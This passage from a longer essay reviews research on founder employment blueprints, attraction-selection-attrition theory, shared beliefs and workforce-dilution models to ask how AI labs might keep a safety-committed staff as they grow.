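Firms would have little reason to keep a founder's employment blueprint if dropping it did no harm. The Stanford researchers therefore looked at what happened to firms that dropped it, starting with how many employees quit.

Baron and colleagues had yearly turnover figures from 101 firms for 1991 to 1995, averaging about 13%. Turnover was higher the more dimensions differed between the founder's blueprint and the chief executive's. In their simplest model, the fitted rate is about 7% a year for a firm that changed nothing, 11% for one change, 15% for two and 21% for three. (The paper gives the difference between none and three as 3.92 points, because it squares the difference between the rates' square roots instead of subtracting one rate from the other.) At these rates, a firm that changed nothing would still have about three-quarters of its original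 staff after four years, and one that changed all three dimensions would have about two-fifths.

Employee turnover was higher in years when the chief executive changed, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes of blueprint. Changing the blueprint may have driven out more people when the first chief executive was still in charge. The researchers suggest that employees had made an unwritten bargain with that person, whose continued presence reminded them that it had been broken. The statistical support for this is weak, but the possibility is relevant to AI companies whose founders still run them.

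Which people left matters more for culture than how many. The newest staff may have quit because they had joined on the strength of an outdated reputation, or long-serving staff may have quit because the company was no longer the one they had joined. Baron and colleagues did not know who had left, but they did know how long the remaining staff had been there. For each blueprint dimension that changed, the share of employees with five years or more at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher, even after allowing for recent turnover. The researchers interpreted this as disenchantment among long-serving staff, but called the analysis exploratory.

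If they are right, a change of blueprint removes the people who could have taught newcomers the earlier way of working. Two more studies that use premature deaths add to this concern. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that losing an employee who had joined in a start-up's first year reduced its employment and revenue for at least ten years, while the harm from losing a later recruit was small and brief. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), by the same two researchers as the founder-turnover study, found that a founder's departure raises staff turnover, especially in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. A founder's exit can therefore drive out the employees most likely to carry on the founder's ways.

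The Stanford turnover results are hard to interpret because nobody knows when the blueprints changed. The researchers had only one answer about each firm's founding and one about 1994 or 1995. Some employees may have quit before the change, and a firm might have changed its blueprint to stop the losses. Baron and colleagues reply that several of the changes with the highest turnover would have been very odd remedies. A company worried about resignations is unlikely to respond by adopting autocracy. They also found no interview in which anyone described changing the culture because too many people were leaving. This makes reversed causation unlikely as the main explanation, but it can't exclude a crisis that caused both the turnover and the change in blueprint.

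### Did changing the blueprint make firms fail?

The 2006 paper counts only failures that came after the interviews, which makes the order of events clearer. Hannan and colleagues counted a firm as failed if it shut down, could not be traced, or sold itself in what press reports described as a failure. By June 2001, 28 of the 154 firms had failed.

Changing the blueprint roughly tripled a surviving firm's chance of failing in a given month, whether or not the firm had also hired an outsider as chief executive. Hiring an outsider without changing the blueprint had no appreciable effect. The researchers conclude that employees can accept a new boss more easily than a new understanding of what their employment means.

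The second half of that conclusion rests on only 18 firms that had hired an outsider and kept the blueprint, and the estimate is so imprecise that a tripling of the hazard is plausible for them too. The plausible effect of changing the blueprint ranges from slightly above no effect to about nine times the hazard.

Results on other measures were mixed. Changing the blueprint made no significant difference to whether a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that went public after the interviews, those that had changed their blueprint without hiring an outsider grew about 5% more slowly in market value each month. Compounded over three years, that difference would leave a firm with a stable blueprint worth almost six times as much, a surprisingly large effect to find in 42 firms during the dot-com boom and bust.

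I think omitted variables are the most serious weakness here. Firms in trouble may be more likely both to change how they treat their staff and to fail, without one causing the other. Hannan and colleagues looked for such a factor, but apart from industry, revenue and age, which they had already taken into account, they found nothing that significantly predicted a change of blueprint. The interviews showed no consensus about the causes. Yet Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the project for Stanford, reports interview evidence that some firms moved to tighter controls under pressure from investors, especially when money was short. She also quotes Hannan saying that such changes are "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure". Taking revenue into account may not capture a shortage of cash.

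Research on replacing founders shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that start-ups whose investors replaced the founder did worse in a simple comparison. But when they used changes in 14 states' non-compete laws, which altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any one company, replacing the founder appeared to improve performance. Hannan and colleagues had no comparable outside change to use, so their tripling might shrink or even reverse if someone could find one.

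Even if the tripling is real, it would be a poor safeguard for a safety culture, because about half the firms changed their blueprint despite the danger. The penalty also seems to apply whichever way a firm changes. Hannan and colleagues searched for particular changes that improved a firm's prospects and found almost none. By that logic, a careless lab that tried to become careful would suffer much as a careful lab would if it tried to relax its standards.

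### The firms that never failed

The project's best-known result is that no firm whose founder had a commitment blueprint failed. This appeals to founders with a mission because it seems to suggest that a company will survive if it hires people who share its values, makes them love working there, and lets them keep each other in line.

The result rests on 11 commitment-blueprint firms, none of which failed. About 18% of all the firms in the analysis failed, so a random group of 11 would have had no failures roughly one time in nine. The record is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%. The paper's table shows a very large negative effect for the commitment blueprint, with a very large test statistic, but Hannan and colleagues explain that such numbers appear whenever a category contains no failures.

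The number 11 also depends on how the researchers classified founders who nearly matched a blueprint. In the 2001 paper they usually counted these founders under the blueprint they resembled, which gave 21 commitment founders. In the 2006 paper they counted only exact matches, because the contrasts between blueprints were then stronger. The famous record therefore leaves out ten firms that were nearly commitment firms.

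Survivorship is a problem here too, because every firm had grown to about ten employees before it entered the sample. If commitment firms struggle to hire their first ten people because they turn away skilled applicants who don't fit, the sample omits the firms that failed as a result. Some of the sampled firms that never failed had dropped the commitment blueprint by the time of the interviews, so their survival can't be credited to keeping it.

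Firms with commitment founders also went public at about three times the rate of firms with engineering founders. After that the advantage disappeared, and firms with star founders grew fastest in market value. According to Rigoglioso's summary, bureaucratic and autocratic firms failed most often, but in the 2006 analysis neither type's failure rate differed significantly from that of engineering firms, and the estimate for bureaucracies was lower. These results suggest that the commitment blueprint was workable in Silicon Valley at a time when many people there thought it wasn't.

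### Loving the company and worrying about harm

The blueprints describe how founders meant to choose and keep employees, but not what those employees were supposed to care about. Two AI labs could both have a commitment blueprint, with hiring for fit and a family atmosphere, while one looked for recruits who worry about catastrophe and the other for recruits eager to ship products. The Stanford coders would have classified both labs the same way. If both blueprints lasted ten years, that would show that a way of hiring can last, but founders could use it to pass on caution or almost any other value.

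Commitment to a company can also work against commitment to safety. A safety-committed person is willing to give up pay, speed or the company's success to reduce the risk of serious harm, and someone who loves the company may be especially unwilling to do that. The engineer with the odd test result might work in a close-knit lab that is about to launch something everyone has worked on for a year. If the group's shared values put caution first, peer control will help her speak up, because her colleagues will expect it. But peer control will make speaking up harder if they mostly share affection for one another and pride in the lab, and a lab that relies on culture may have no formal procedure she can use instead.

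The outcomes in the Stanford papers don't help to separate these cases. The papers measure whether firms stayed in business, went public, grew in value and kept staff, and a lab that put safety first might sometimes have to do worse on all four.

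## Attraction, selection and attrition: the argument premise by premise

The Stanford researchers asked founders how they meant to choose employees. Schneider had already made a bolder claim about such choices in his 1987 article "The People Make the Place", which set out the attraction-selection-attrition model. His argument has five steps.

1. People are drawn to organizations whose members resemble them.
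2. Organizations choose applicants who fit.
3. People who turn out not to fit leave.
4. So the members of an organization grow more alike.
5. So the members determine the organization's structure and culture.

Psychologists call the fourth step the homogeneity hypothesis. It predicts that people within a firm become more similar to each other than to people in other firms.

In Schneider's account, the founder starts the cycle because the founder's goals attract the first recruits. Schein (1983) also traced a young company's culture to its founder, but he focused on how founders create and embed that culture. For Schneider, a founder could shape a company simply by having goals that attract some applicants and deter others.

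The last step reverses the claim that culture follows structure. The publisher's description of *The People Make the Place*, a later book in Schneider's honor, calls structure, climate and culture "fundamentally a reflection" of an organization's people. On this view, the drivers on Hopkins's railway cared about punctuality because the railway had collected punctual people, and such people had also set the fines for lateness. Three decades later, Schneider (2020) still held much the same view in *People Management in Work Organizations*. He said the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes failed because the companies had different kinds of people.

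A founder can preserve caution through recruiting only if the first four steps are true of caution. The fifth affects whether the founder should put more effort into hiring or into rules.

### Who applies

In *Do People Make the Place?* (1988), Bretz, Ash and Dreher tested the first step directly, which they believed nobody had done before. They gave 211 students, most of them in their final year, a personality test covering 14 needs, such as achievement and affiliation. Each student then watched two five-minute tapes of campus interviews in which a recruiter described an employer. One employer rewarded individual performance, while the other rewarded loyalty and collective results, partly through profit sharing and stock options. The students then had to accept one of two job offers, knowing that salary, location and prospects were about the same.

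If people choose employers like themselves, competitive students should prefer an individualistic employer and sociable students a collective one. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* (Bretz and Dreher, 1990) reports little support for this prediction. The 116 students who chose the individualistic employer scored a little higher on need for achievement (56.1 against 53.9), but chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on any other need, including affiliation. A formula that combined all 14 needs correctly predicted the choices of 60% of students, which was not significantly better than chance. When the researchers later grouped the needs into broader factors, the students differed significantly on one, orientation toward work.

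This is weak support for attraction, but the test was not very powerful. The gap in need for achievement was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of this size would miss a true gap that small more than half the time. Most of the students had never held a full-time job, and they knew each employer only from a short tape about how it managed and rewarded people. Someone who applies to an AI lab may have followed its founders' public arguments for years, so attraction could be much stronger there.

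Studies that ask people to describe themselves and their favorite employer find a resemblance, but it could arise just because people tend to describe both themselves and the places they like in flattering terms. Bretz and Dreher dismissed one study of graduate schools on similar grounds, saying it mostly showed that students prefer schools with good images.

### Who gets hired

Recruiters want people who fit. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, found that elite professional service firms looked for competent candidates who also shared their tastes, experiences, leisure pursuits and style of self-presentation. Billsberry (2004), in *Selecting for Fit*, describes a Toyota operation that screened 50,000 applications for 3,000 jobs and put each successful applicant through at least 18 hours of selection, including a test of attitudes toward work. But few employers are this thorough.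 Schneider cites research by Peter Cappelli showing that employers make about 60% of hires without any formal test of ability, job knowledge or aptitude.

Companies that want to hire people who fit may not succeed in doing so. Billsberry measured the work values of 412 applicants for graduate jobs at nine British utility companies, and compared them with each company's values as its senior managers described them. How closely the two matched had no relationship with who received an offer. Applicants whose values resembled the personal values of people in the hiring department did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.115. Among applicants who reached a first interview, those who passed matched the senior managers' description a little less closely than those who failed. All his measures of fit together explained about 3% of the variation in how far applicants got.

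An earlier study by Daniel Cable and Timothy Judge, which Billsberry reviews, was more favorable to Schneider. It covered 38 interviewers recruiting at an American university. When interviewers saw a match between a candidate's values and their company's, they were more likely to recommend the candidate, and the company was more likely to make an offer. But the interviewers supplied the description of the company's values, and nobody checked it against their colleagues' views.

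The two studies are compatible if interviewers choose people who match their own idea of the company. That would be a serious problem for a founder, because the company would take on the interviewers' values. A lab that publishes an admirable statement about safety could still end up with staff who mainly value speed, if the managers who hire them do.

### Who leaves

Bretz and Dreher had unusually good data on attrition. A multinational oil company had given a personality test to 529 managers, professionals and technical staff it hired between 1964 and 1966, and 174 of them were still there fifteen years later. If misfits leave, those who stayed should have been more alike than the whole intake, or at least different on average from those who left. But the researchers found no significant difference in the averages or the spread on the test's ten scales. Their sample was large enough to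 give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained just 1% of the variation.

The result is hard to dismiss, though it comes from one company. One possible explanation is that the company tested people after hiring them, when selection might already have removed the worst misfits. Another is that personality is the wrong thing to measure. A shy person can work happily among extroverts, but staying at a company whose aims seem wrong is harder. Bretz and Dreher suggested that researchers look at attitudes, values and interests instead.

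Research on person-organization fit usually defines fit as the match between a person's values and the organization's. In *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), Chatman followed the early careers of 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted faster, and those who matched best were more satisfied and stayed longer. So the evidence that people leave over values is stronger than the evidence that they leave over personality.

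### Values on arrival and values learned later

Schneider's three processes leave out socialization, which can also make a firm's members alike. Chatman separated it from selection by measuring recruits' values on arrival and again later, and found that both mattered. Recruits who went through the most vigorous socialization later fit their firm's values better than those who received less.

This helps a founder in one way, since a lab can partly correct for imperfect hiring afterwards. It also means a like-minded staff is poor evidence of careful hiring.

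### Whether members grow alike

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested the homogeneity hypothesis on about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations across American industry. Managers' personalities differed between organizations more than chance would produce, even after the researchers accounted for each organization's industry.

Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that this kind of test compares the average personalities of different organizations, so a positive result doesn't show that the people inside each one are alike. Suppose two labs have 100 managers each, and their scores for caution average 52 at one lab and 48 at the other, with a standard deviation of 10 across all 200. The difference between the labs would easily pass a significance test, but the standard deviation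 within each lab could still be 9.8, only 2% lower than for the two combined.

A 2021 European replication measured how similar managers' personalities were within organizations, using 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries. Like the American study, it found that organizations differed from one another. But agreement in personality was only 10 to 39% within organizations, compared with 56 to 68% within countries. The researchers concluded that organizations may be less homogeneous than earlier work had suggested. The figures for individual firms must be rough, because the average organization contributed only about 17 managers. Even so, measuring agreement within organizations tests Schneider's prediction better than comparing their averages does.

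Both studies collected data at a single point in time, but the hypothesis is about change. Oh and colleagues used several waves of data and found that members became more alike over time, to varying degrees. Selection contributed most to this convergence, while attraction contributed most to the differences between organizations. The convergence was strongest for extraversion, possibly because interviewers can observe it directly, which they can't do with a candidate's behavior shortly before a launch.

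### Occupation mistaken for character

These studies can easily mislead. For example, Schneider writes that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people enter those occupations. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why one accounting firm differs from another. Jackson and Chung warn that personality and values are related to choice of occupation, so researchers who ignore occupation may credit personality with effects that come from divisions between occupational groups.

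Two AI labs can differ in their average concern about risk just because they employ different mixes of occupations. If researchers at both labs average 60 on a scale of concern and salespeople average 40, a lab with 70% researchers and 30% salespeople will average 54, and a lab with the reverse mix will average 46. Comparing organizations within an industry, as Schneider and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because their mixes can still be very different. Bretz and colleagues avoided it by starting their tapes partway through the interview, so that no particular job came up. Billsberry chose utility companies because they employ people from many occupations.

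The size of the problem depends on how strongly occupations sort people. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy examined this in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (2025), using a survey that followed thousands of German workers between 2005 and 2017. As expected, similar people joined similar occupations, people who differed from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and people who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike.

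But the effects were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 90, the average difference between two workers' personalities in 2005 was 23.4 for all pairs and 22.8 for pairs in the same occupation. Differences in personality, age and gender together explained at most 0.3% of the variation in how far apart people's new occupations were. In the first four years, workers who stayed in an occupation differed by an average of 22.85 points from each other and 22.90 points from those who left it.

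If occupation sorts personalities this weakly, it probably can't explain large personality differences between firms. It could matter more for attitudes to AI risk, because safety researchers, unlike salespeople, have to take the risk seriously as part of their job.

### From people to structure

Even if a lab's staff were completely uniform, that would not prove Schneider's last step. A lab that pays large bonuses for early launches may attract impatient people, who then work under hurried procedures. Schneider would attribute those procedures to the staff, and Hopkins would attribute them to the bonuses. Testing the two explanations would require changing either the staff or the bonus rules while keeping the other the same.

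The tests of attraction, hiring and exit did neither, since they measured people but not structure. Hopkins's Korean shipyard comes closer, because a new penalty for managers reportedly changed safety behavior at once, while most of the workforce presumably stayed the same. That counts against the strong claim that people fundamentally determine how an organization behaves. The Stanford firms support a weaker claim, because the founder's ideas about employment predicted how much management a firm later had. But this shows the influence of one powerful person, and Schneider's conclusion was about the whole membership.

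### Why managers hire people who agree with them

The economist Eric Van den Steen reached a conclusion like Schneider's from different assumptions. His theory is about beliefs, so it is more relevant to safety than most research on personality. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2005), he assumes that people can sincerely disagree about the right course of action and that a firm's performance depends on its employees' decisions.

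Suppose Ann, who runs a lab, is 80% sure that the right response to an odd test result is to delay the launch. She can hire Ben, who agrees with her, or Cal, who is 80% sure that the right response is to go ahead. Each would act on his own view. Ann expects Ben to be right 80% of the time and Cal only 20%, so she will go to some trouble to find someone like Ben. For the same reason, Ben would rather work for Ann than for a manager who thinks like Cal. Ann ends up with a like-minded staff as a side effect of wanting good decisions, though nobody set out to create a culture.

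The second part of the theory is shared learning. People who work together see the same decisions turn out well or badly, so their beliefs converge. The journal version, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), stresses how managers direct what their staff learn. If Ann always delays, her staff will learn a lot about delays and very little about what would have happened without them.

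We should therefore expect beliefs to be more alike in older and more successful firms, among more important employees, and where employees make important decisions. We should also expect managers to be especially selective about early hires. The culture can survive turnover because existing employees screen their own replacements. A successful firm's strong culture may be a product of its success, so a founder shouldn't assume that copying a successful lab's culture will bring the same results.

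The theory also implies that, from an outsider's point of view, firms will have too much agreement. Someone who thinks Ben and Cal are equally likely to be right sees no benefit in hiring Ben and considers Ann's effort to find him wasted. Cal could run an equally united lab that always goes ahead, and the mechanism does not favor whichever of the two is right.

Shared learning may even work against caution. Suppose a new engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that every launch at the lab carries a 5% risk of disaster, and a 50% chance that the launches carry no risk. After 20 launches without a disaster, she should lower her estimate of the chance that they are risky from 50% to about 26%. If her colleagues began worried and saw the same launches, they too can reason correctly and become much less worried. This can happen without the lab hiring anyone careless, even if the launches were dangerous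 all along.

### Whether the findings carry over to safety

Nearly all the research on Schneider's model concerns personality or general work values, and none of the studies described here measured concern about AI. Sorting might be stronger for safety values than for personality, because an applicant can find out what a lab's leaders have said about catastrophic risk far more easily than how extraverted its staff are. Someone who thinks a company's product could cause a catastrophe also has an unusually good reason to avoid working there or to quit.

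On the other hand, candidates can learn what to say about safety. A shy person would struggle to seem outgoing through a day of interviews, but a candidate who cares little about risk can read the lab's published policies and sound convincing. Opinions about risk may also change faster than personality, as new evidence arrives or as years pass without an accident. Even if a lab selected perfectly, it could find five years later that the people it hired think differently.

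A safety-committed person needs both the belief that serious harm is possible and the willingness to give something up to prevent it. Van den Steen's theory is mainly about beliefs, while research on person-organization fit is mainly about values, which are closer to willingness. Interviewers can ask about beliefs directly, but willingness is harder to check until caution requires a sacrifice, and by then the lab has usually hired the person. So even if all of a lab's staff share the founders' beliefs, that is only modest evidence that they would act as the founders would.

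### The price of agreement

Schneider thought the process he described could harm an organization. As Bretz and colleagues summarize his warning, a homogeneous organization becomes less able to respond to changes and threats. It stagnates, then declines and eventually dies unless it fights the forces that made it homogeneous. Jackson and Chung's review of research on workplace diversity gives this some support. Studies associate diversity with more innovation and better strategic decisions, although it can also increase conflict and turnover. Most of those studies measured differences in traits such as age, sex and education, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreements over risk.

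*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) models the trade-off for beliefs. In the model, people who share beliefs delegate more, monitor each other less, communicate more and coordinate faster, but they also experiment less and collect less information. Most companies might accept that trade-off, but it is worse for a lab whose main danger may be something nobody there has thought of. If everyone at a lab worries about models that deceive their makers, they may all be careful about risk and test for deception very well, yet never check whether a contractor's password gives access to the models.

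A staff that agrees about risk may therefore report less dissent, and the silence will be difficult to interpret. People may have no concerns, share a blind spot, or keep their concerns to themselves. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, use a theoretical model to show how shared beliefs can give rise to norms that people enforce even against their own views, and find that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. At a lab that people badly want to belong to, most engineers might privately think that launches have become too hasty, yet disapprove of a colleague who says so. At a lab that is very worried about risk, they might instead be unwilling to call a cherished test useless.

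The usual reply is that people can share values and still judge differently. Two engineers might both be willing to lose a year's bonus to prevent a disaster, while one thinks an odd test result is a warning and the other thinks it is a bug. Their disagreement is useful because each can assume that the other is arguing in good faith. The research is compatible with this reply. Bretz and Dreher note that people differ on thousands of measurable characteristics, so a staff could be alike in one and varied in most of the others. The European replication also suggests that people may fit an organization by supplying what their colleagues lack.

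The reply seems right in principle, but it depends on hiring for values without also hiring for opinions. Ann's reasons for preferring Ben apply to his opinions, and she would have to resist them deliberately. If she asks applicants how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, she will tend to hire people who share her forecast. She may learn more about their willingness to make sacrifices for caution by asking what they did the last time they thought an employer was taking a dangerous risk, and she may then hire some people who think her forecast is wrong.

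## How growth, hiring errors and exit change a workforce

An interviewer who asks candidates about past sacrifices will still hire some people who would never make one. Such people take years to become a large part of the staff at a lab that hardly grows, but when a lab doubles every year, most employees are recent hires, and hiring errors can soon matter more than the founders' views. Workforce dilution is the resulting fall in the share of staff who hold the founders' values, and is separate from the dilution of shareholdings.

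### Harrison and Carroll's simulations

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a simulation of this process in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). Each member of the simulated organization has a score for how fully they have absorbed its culture. The simulation repeats hiring, socialization and exit many times and tracks the average score, as Takahashi (2021) explains in *Factors Affecting the Spread of Organizational Culture* (in Japanese).

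The rates of entry, growth and turnover determine how many people join. A more selective organization recruits people whose scores are higher and vary less. After people join, management raises their scores through training, and colleagues influence one another's scores. Scores decay without such contact. People with low scores are more likely to leave, either because they reject the culture or because the organization dismisses them. Others leave for unrelated reasons.

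Harrison and Carroll used the model to compare kinds of organization. Brahm and Poblete (2024), in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, give as examples Japanese firms with long-term employment, government bureaucracies, and American corporations that keep employees at arm's length. They also point out that Harrison and Carroll chose the growth setting, and that culture had no effect on performance in the model. A simulated firm's culture therefore can't make it grow or fail.

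Selective hiring and vigorous socialization by management both raised the average score, as most people would expect. Surprisingly, organizations that grew fast settled at a high level of culture. Turnover made almost no difference.

This is probably because growth in the 1991 model affects how many people join but not how carefully the organization picks them. If recruits score higher than the existing staff, whose scores have been decaying, hiring more of them raises the average. Takahashi rebuilt the model so that recruiters lower their standards when they have many places to fill, and the result reversed. Leaving turnover aside, an applicant with a score of 0.3 out of 1 has a 37% chance of being hired at a growth rate of 10%, and a 65% chance at a growth rate of 50%. For an applicant with a score of 0.8, the chance rises only from 82% to 90%. After 100 rounds, each step from low to medium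 to high growth lowered the average score by about 2 points out of 100.

Takahashi concedes that the reversal follows almost automatically from the new assumption. The 2 points also mean little, because the settings don't come from real firms. Still, the two versions together suggest that growth may do less harm directly than through its effect on hiring standards. A lab could check for this effect by comparing the share of candidates its interviewers pass this year with last year's share.

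In Takahashi's version, turnover raised the average score because poorly matched people left and recruiters hired better matches. Carroll drew a similar lesson for mergers, telling LaPlante (2006) that selective hiring, socialization by management and the departure of people who don't fit had the strongest effects. He also warned that the advice about departures depends on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. Following that advice would be a mistake for a safety-minded founder if the cautious employees were the ones who felt out of place.

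Harrison and Carroll's later work makes the 1991 result on growth look less general. In a 1998 paper, they found that organizations in their model with a wide mix of long-serving and new staff usually also had a more mixed culture, but the strength of the link depended on the context. Their 2006 book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, extends the model to subjects including top management teams, networks of influence and mergers. In their simulations of mergers, growth made it harder for two cultures to combine, while shrinking made it easier.

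### A model simple enough to work by hand

A much simpler model shows how growth changes a workforce when hiring standards stay fixed. Suppose each employee is either committed to safety or not. Let p be the committed share of staff and s the committed share of new hires. Each year a fraction q of the staff quits, and the lab grows by a fraction g.

For every 100 employees at the start of the year, 100(1 − q) stay, and a share p of those are committed. The lab has to end the year with 100(1 + g) people, so it hires 100(g + q), of whom a share s are committed. Adding the two groups of committed people and dividing by the new headcount gives the new share:

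new p = [(1 − q)p + (g + q)s] / (1 + g)

Subtracting s from both sides shows where this leads:

new p − s = (p − s) × (1 − q) / (1 + g)

Each year, the gap between the committed share of staff and the committed share of new hires, s, is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 + g), where q is the fraction of staff who quit and g is the lab's growth rate. This factor is below one whenever the lab grows or anybody quits, so the committed share of staff eventually approaches s, whatever it was under the founders. Faster growth speeds up this change but doesn't affect the final share.

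An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. A lab starts with 100 people, 90 of them committed. Each year it doubles in size, 10% of its staff quit, and 40% of its hires are committed. In the first year it keeps 81 committed people and hires 44 more, so 125 of its 200 people are committed. The last column of the table shows the same lab if it only replaced the people who quit.

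| Year | Headcount if doubling | Committed share if doubling | Original staff as a share of headcount | Committed share with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 200 | 63% | 45% | 85% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 20% | 81% |
| 3 | 800 | 45% | 9% | 76% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 42% | 4% | 73% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 41% | under 2% | 70% |

Half the gap closes in about six and a half years if the lab doesn't grow, but in less than one year if its workforce doubles annually. Most of the damage therefore happens early, while the lab is still small enough for the founders to think they know everyone.

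The founders may not notice that committed staff have become a minority in the company, because the number of committed staff keeps rising, from 90 to about 1,310 in five years. A founder who goes to the safety team's weekly meeting will see a bigger crowd each year.

This arithmetic counts against at least the version of imprinting theory in which founders leave a mark by choosing like-minded early staff. If s stays at 40%, the effect of those early choices fades at a steady rate, so something else has to preserve the imprint. The founders might influence later hiring, newcomers might adopt the views of the people they join, or a few people might have far more than their share of influence.

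### Where the committed share of hires comes from

s depends on who applies and on how well interviews distinguish committed applicants from others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. For example, if 200 of 1,000 applicants are committed, an interview that passes 80% of them and 30% of the others lets through 160 committed people and 240 others. s is then 160/400, or 40%.

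Most hires are therefore uncommitted, even though the interview looks fairly discriminating. Uncommitted applicants outnumber committed ones by four to one, so even a modest error rate among them results in many uncommitted hires. To make 90% of hires committed from the same pool, the interview would have to be 36 times as likely to pass a committed applicant as an uncommitted one. If it still passed 80% of committed applicants, it could pass only about 2% of uncommitted ones.

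Coaching makes the interview worse at screening out uncommitted applicants. Suppose applicants learn from friends and online guides what the lab likes to hear about safety, and the pass rate for uncommitted applicants rises from 30% to 60%. Now 160 committed people and 480 others pass the interview, and s falls to 25%. Recruiters might be pleased, because they would fill posts faster and meet more candidates who talk sensibly about risk.

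A second interview would help if its errors were independent of the first interview's. At the original pass rates, 128 committed people and 72 others would pass both rounds, which raises s to 64%. But the errors are probably related, because someone who prepared to talk about safety in the first interview is also prepared for the second. The second round also halves the number of people who pass. A lab that has to hire 1,100 people this year would need about 5,500 applicants instead of 2,750, so a fast-growing lab will be tempted to drop the extra round. Takahashi added this link between growth and standards to the simulation.

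Interviewers also change as a lab grows. Wei Cai, who studies how firms manage culture, told Columbia Business School that leaders are more likely to lose control of it once a growing firm has several offices with different selection processes. Leaders can also lose control within one office. Suppose only committed interviewers can tell which applicants are committed, while the others pass 80% of all applicants, and each applicant meets one interviewer chosen at random from the staff. In the doubling lab, the committed share would then be 33% after three years instead of 45%, and would settle at about 23% instead of 40%. The share falls further because uncommitted hires go on to interview later applicants. The attraction-selection-attrition model predicts that staff will hire people like themselves, which works against the founders once their supporters no longer do most of the interviews.

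### Newcomers who change their minds

So far, nobody in the simple model has changed their values after joining. Chatman's study of auditors found that firms shift recruits' values, so suppose the doubling lab converts 20% of its uncommitted staff each year, including that year's hires. The long-run committed share then rises from 40% to about 59%. If the lab converted only staff who had already been there a year, the share would be about 48%, so it matters a good deal whether a lab starts teaching people when they arrive.

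Growth now affects the share of committed staff a lab settles at, as well as how quickly it gets there. A lab with the same conversion rate but no growth would settle at about 83% committed, because people stay long enough to become committed. When a lab doubles in size every year, more than half its staff have been there for less than a year.

A conversion rate of 20% a year may be optimistic, since it implies that the lab persuades about two-thirds of the doubters who stay five years. Research on migrants offers a rough comparison, because they also join an established group as adults. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) reviewed studies of how migrants' values change and found that the first generation rarely adopts local values completely, while their children often move about halfway. Some values shift a lot and others hardly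 at all. Values about work may be easier to change than those learned in childhood, but that doesn't mean every engineer will come round.

The other weak assumption is that conversion happens in only one direction. Mesoudi models conformity, in which people are disproportionately likely to copy the most common view around them. The model's migration equation has the same form as the hiring equation, and without social learning, migration also erases the differences between groups. But Mesoudi found that surprisingly little conformity among newcomers could maintain realistic differences between societies. Those societies take in newcomers slowly, however. Migrants made up about 13% of the British population in 2015, whereas new hires make up 55% of the doubling lab every year.

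Another invented rule adds conformity to the simple model. Each year, after hiring, 20% of the people who hold the minority view switch to the majority view. The worried lab starts with 90% of its staff committed and the unworried lab with 10%. At both labs, 40% of new hires are committed and 10% of staff quit each year. If both grow by 50% a year, the worried lab settles at about 63% committed and the unworried lab at about 25%. The difference between their founders lasts indefinitely, even though both labs hire from the same pool.

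If both labs double every year instead, the worried lab loses its majority in the fourth year. Peer pressure then works against caution, and both labs end up at about 28%. The tipping point is growth of 80% a year, though that figure depends on the invented rates. When people copy the majority, a lab may keep its culture through years of fairly fast growth and then lose it in one hiring spree, even if the quality of its hires doesn't change.

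Laboratory experiments support the idea that the pace of growth matters. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) had people play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pot or keep their money. They then moved players from a larger, less cooperative group into a small cooperative one, either all at once or one at a time. Adding players one at a time led to more cooperation and left both the original members and the newcomers better off.

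In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber studied games in which everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Groups that start large never coordinate well in these games, but researchers can build a large group that does by starting with a small one and adding people who know its history. *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* later tested limits on entry to a high-performing group and found that admitting one newcomer per period or requiring an entry exam was effective.

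Some safety problems resemble the least-effort game, because one person who leaves a password exposed can undo everyone else's care. Others are more like the common pot, because an engineer who skips a slow test gets the credit for an early launch while everyone shares the risk. The experiments involved small groups playing for a short time and for modest sums. They provide good evidence that the order and pace of entry can matter, but little evidence about what pace a company of thousands could handle.

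### When committed people quit more often

The simple model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to quit. Differential exit means that people who hold the founders' values quit at a different rate from people who don't. In a hypothetical company, again without socialization, 20% of committed staff quit each year, compared with 5% of everyone else. As before, 40% of hires are committed.

While the lab doubles every year, the long-run committed share is about 37%, only three percentage points lower than if everyone quit at the same rate. Once growth stops, the committed share falls toward 14%.

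At those quitting rates, a committed employee stays about five years on average and an uncommitted one about twenty. In a lab of constant size, every 100 hires, 40 of them committed, eventually supply 200 years of work from committed people (40 × 5) and 1,200 years from the others (60 × 20). Committed people therefore do 200/1,400 of the work, or 14%. In a doubling lab, most people arrived within the past year and have had little chance to quit, so the committed share of staff stays close to the 40% among hires.

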